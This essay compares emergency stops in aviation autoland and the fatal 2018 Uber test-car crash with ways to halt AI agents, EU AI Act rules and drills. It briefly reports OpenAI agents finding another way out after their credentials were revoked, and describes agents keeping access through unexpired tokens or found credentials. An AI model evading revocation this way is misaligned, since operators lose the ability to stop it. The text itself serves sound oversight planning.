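A market can stay halted while people decide what to do next, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Its safe state is on a runway, and getting there may take many minutes of correct actions.

Garmin's Autoland lands a small aircraft when its pilot can no longer fly. It can choose an airport and runway, prepare the aircraft for landing, brake after touchdown and shut down the engine (Plane & Pilot, *Huge Milestone*). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it on the Piper M600 in May 2020. The last tests included coordination with air traffic control (FLYING, *Piper and Garmin Certify Autoland on Halo M600SLS*). One was a live test at Garden City, Kansas, with the FAA on board (50SKYSHADES, *Garden City Airport Key Role in Piper Halo Safety System Autoland Certification*).

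Controllers are part of the response because they have to keep other aircraft out of the way. European certification on another aircraft, the Daher TBM 940, included a full test that involved air traffic services. *Emergency Autoland*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), also urges control centres to plan for an automatic emergency landing. Testing the aircraft alone would not show whether they had done so.

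The first reported emergency use of Autoland came on 20 December 2025, more than five years after it was certified. A King Air B200 carrying two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. At that height, people without extra oxygen can think clearly for only a few minutes. The Air Current quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, as saying that an automatic descent system and Autoland both engaged as designed. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

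The pilots were conscious and had put on oxygen masks. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that they deliberately left the system in control. By the operator's account, Autoland had engaged by itself, although the headline could suggest that the pilots switched it on. This arrangement suits situations with little time to respond, because the aircraft begins to descend without waiting for a decision and a capable pilot can still intervene.

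The landing is good evidence that the whole sequence can work outside a test. According to King Air Magazine, the aircraft dated from 1984 and had received Autoland only ten months earlier, so the system worked even in an old aircraft that was not designed around it. But this is only one success, and two alert pilots could have corrected a mistake. Most of the public account comes from the operator and Garmin. The FAA was investigating, and AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, was deciding whether to investigate too.

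### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the collision.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
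|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected the woman but the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software repeatedly changed the classification, discarding her previous movements each time |
| 1.2 | The software recognised that a collision was imminent, and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | An alert sounded and the software began a plan to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator took hold of the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

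Radar detected an object in good time, but the software took another 4.4 seconds to recognise the danger. Uber's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software was meant to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it gave her no warning.

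When the delay ended, the software did not brake hard. Uber had limited automatic braking to about 0.7 g and programmed the car to slow only gradually if braking at that limit could not prevent the collision. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the point of collision and would have needed about 21 metres to stop at that rate. The brakes need a moment to reach full force, but braking hard at that point would have prevented the impact or made it much slower.

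The car, a Volvo, came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system disabled whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the true benefit may have been smaller.

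With the Volvo system off, the operator was the only backup, and her phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the centre console. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. For a danger that needs an immediate reaction, a person who looks away a third of the time has a PFD of at least 0.3, which is far too high for SIL 1.

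About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. Given that response time, an alert 0.2 seconds before impact was useless, and even one at 1.2 seconds would probably have come too late. The NTSB concluded that if she had been watching the road, she would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact. A police officer at the scene could later see a similarly dressed pedestrian from 637 feet away, a distance the car would cover in nearly ten seconds at 45 mph.

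The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising operators weakly and doing too little about complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. People, including airport screeners, become less watchful when dangers are rare, and this operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. The car had a camera facing her, so Uber could have checked recordings for inattention before anyone was hurt. After the crash, Uber allowed Volvo's braking system to operate alongside its own and changed its software to brake as hard as its limit allowed, even when braking could not prevent a collision.

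### Stopping an AI service

The operator of an AI service can pause an agent's run, revoke its credentials for other systems, or switch users to a simpler system. Each action can leave part of the danger in place.

| Action | What may remain | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the run | Programs the agent has started on other computers | Whether every related program stops |
| Revoke credentials | Access that stays valid until it expires, or other credentials the agent has found | How long the old access keeps working |
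| Switch to a simpler system | Unfinished requests, and data the simpler system cannot read | Whether it can handle peak load with current data |

Credentials are often temporary tokens, and some services accept a token until it expires without checking whether anyone has revoked it. Suppose tokens last an hour and an agent could do serious damage in ten minutes. If the operator revokes access at a random moment, there is an 83 per cent chance that the agent's token will have more than ten minutes left. A tester would discover this by timing how long the agent keeps its access, but not by checking only that the revocation command ran.

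Revoking an agent's credentials may also leave other routes to the danger open. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials before the Hugging Face break-in, but the agents later found another way out.

Stopping can also cause damage. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database, deleting each from the old one after copying it. If someone stops it after 6,000, a website that reads only the old database will be missing 60 per cent of the records, and switching it to the new one would leave it without the other 40 per cent.

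Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the old records until the agent has copied and checked them all. They should also stop test runs during steps that are unsafe to interrupt. If an agent spends 5 per cent of its time in such steps, ten random stops have only a 40 per cent chance of interrupting at least one (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>). Testers who know which steps are risky can interrupt them deliberately, on a copy of the data.

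### Who may stop it, and what takes over

Responders lose time if they have to find a manager who can approve a stop. They may also let a dangerous job continue, as OpenAI's on-call staff did with a hacking test in June 2026. Stopping a worthless test run is an easy decision, so a drill should include an ambiguous alert and a valuable job.

One sensible arrangement is to let any responder pause a run but require a designated person to restart it. A mistaken pause then delays the run a little, and nobody can restart a dangerous run merely because it is late or expensive. The EU rule on repeated trades works similarly. Senior staff should also agree in advance not to punish responders for reasonable false alarms.

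The fallback needs its own test at full load. Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 customer requests a minute, and its fallback, a simpler program, has passed every weekly test at 50 requests a minute. If the fallback can handle only 600 a minute, it will leave 400 unanswered every minute, and customers who try again will add to the load. If the fallback is a team of people, the operator has to check that enough of them are available and still know how to do the work.

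The trading rule's standard of twice the recent peak is a reasonable target for critical services. Operators can also run failover exercises, as they would for a standby computer, and should eventually hold some at busy times.

### The EU AI Act and emergency plans

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, people overseeing high-risk AI systems must be able to intervene or to interrupt the systems with a stop button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. High-risk systems are mainly those used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring or credit decisions, and safety components of regulated products. Organisations that use a high-risk system must also suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk.

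Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 14 sets no maximum stopping time and no interval for testing the stop procedure, so it leaves out much of what the EU already requires of trading firms. Many internal coding and research agents would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

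Governments have also begun to plan for AI emergencies. In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which explains how companies and governments can share information about security incidents involving AI. It drew on two tabletop exercises (discussions of an imaginary incident) held in 2024. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the US government published in July 2025, called for adding AI to national incident-response standards and playbooks.

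Tabletop exercises are cheap and can reveal that two teams each expect the other to act, but they do not show whether a stop command works or how long it takes. Developers could find out both by following a tabletop exercise with a timed drill on a running system, and could then publish how long each step took.

### Automatic or human-ordered stops

The main argument for automatic stops is speed. In March 2020, the futures exchange that relied on a telephone call stopped trading about a minute after each trigger, and the person in the Uber car had a fifth of a second to respond to the alert. Automatic stops also work at night, and the value of a job doesn't delay them. OpenAI's planned automatic pause would have this advantage when no one answers a critical alert.

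When an alert is ambiguous or a stop could do harm, people are better placed than an automatic system to decide. They may know that an agent is halfway through a delicate repair, or that hospital staff are relying on the service. An automatic stop also lets attackers shut the service down by faking signs of danger.

A simple calculation can help to choose between them. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, q the chance that waiting for a person would be too late, H the cost of the harm and c the cost of an unnecessary stop. If a person would dismiss every false alarm without stopping the service, an automatic stop is better on average when:

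p × q × H > (1 − p) × c

Suppose that one alert in 100 is real, waiting would be too late for half of the real ones, and an unnecessary stop costs £1,000. An automatic stop is then worthwhile if the harm would cost more than £198,000. If a better detector makes one alert in ten real, this threshold falls to £18,000. Reducing the cost of an unnecessary stop also lowers the threshold, for example by saving an agent's work so that it can continue after a false alarm.

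For most AI agents, the best arrangement is probably an automatic pause that a person can reverse, with people deciding on anything harder to undo, such as deleting the agent's work or shutting down a service that customers need. If harm could come within minutes, the pause should take effect immediately. If harm would take hours, the software can first give a responder time to dismiss the alert. Some drills should then leave the alert unanswered, because if responders always reply in time, the automatic pause never runs and nobody will know whether it still works.
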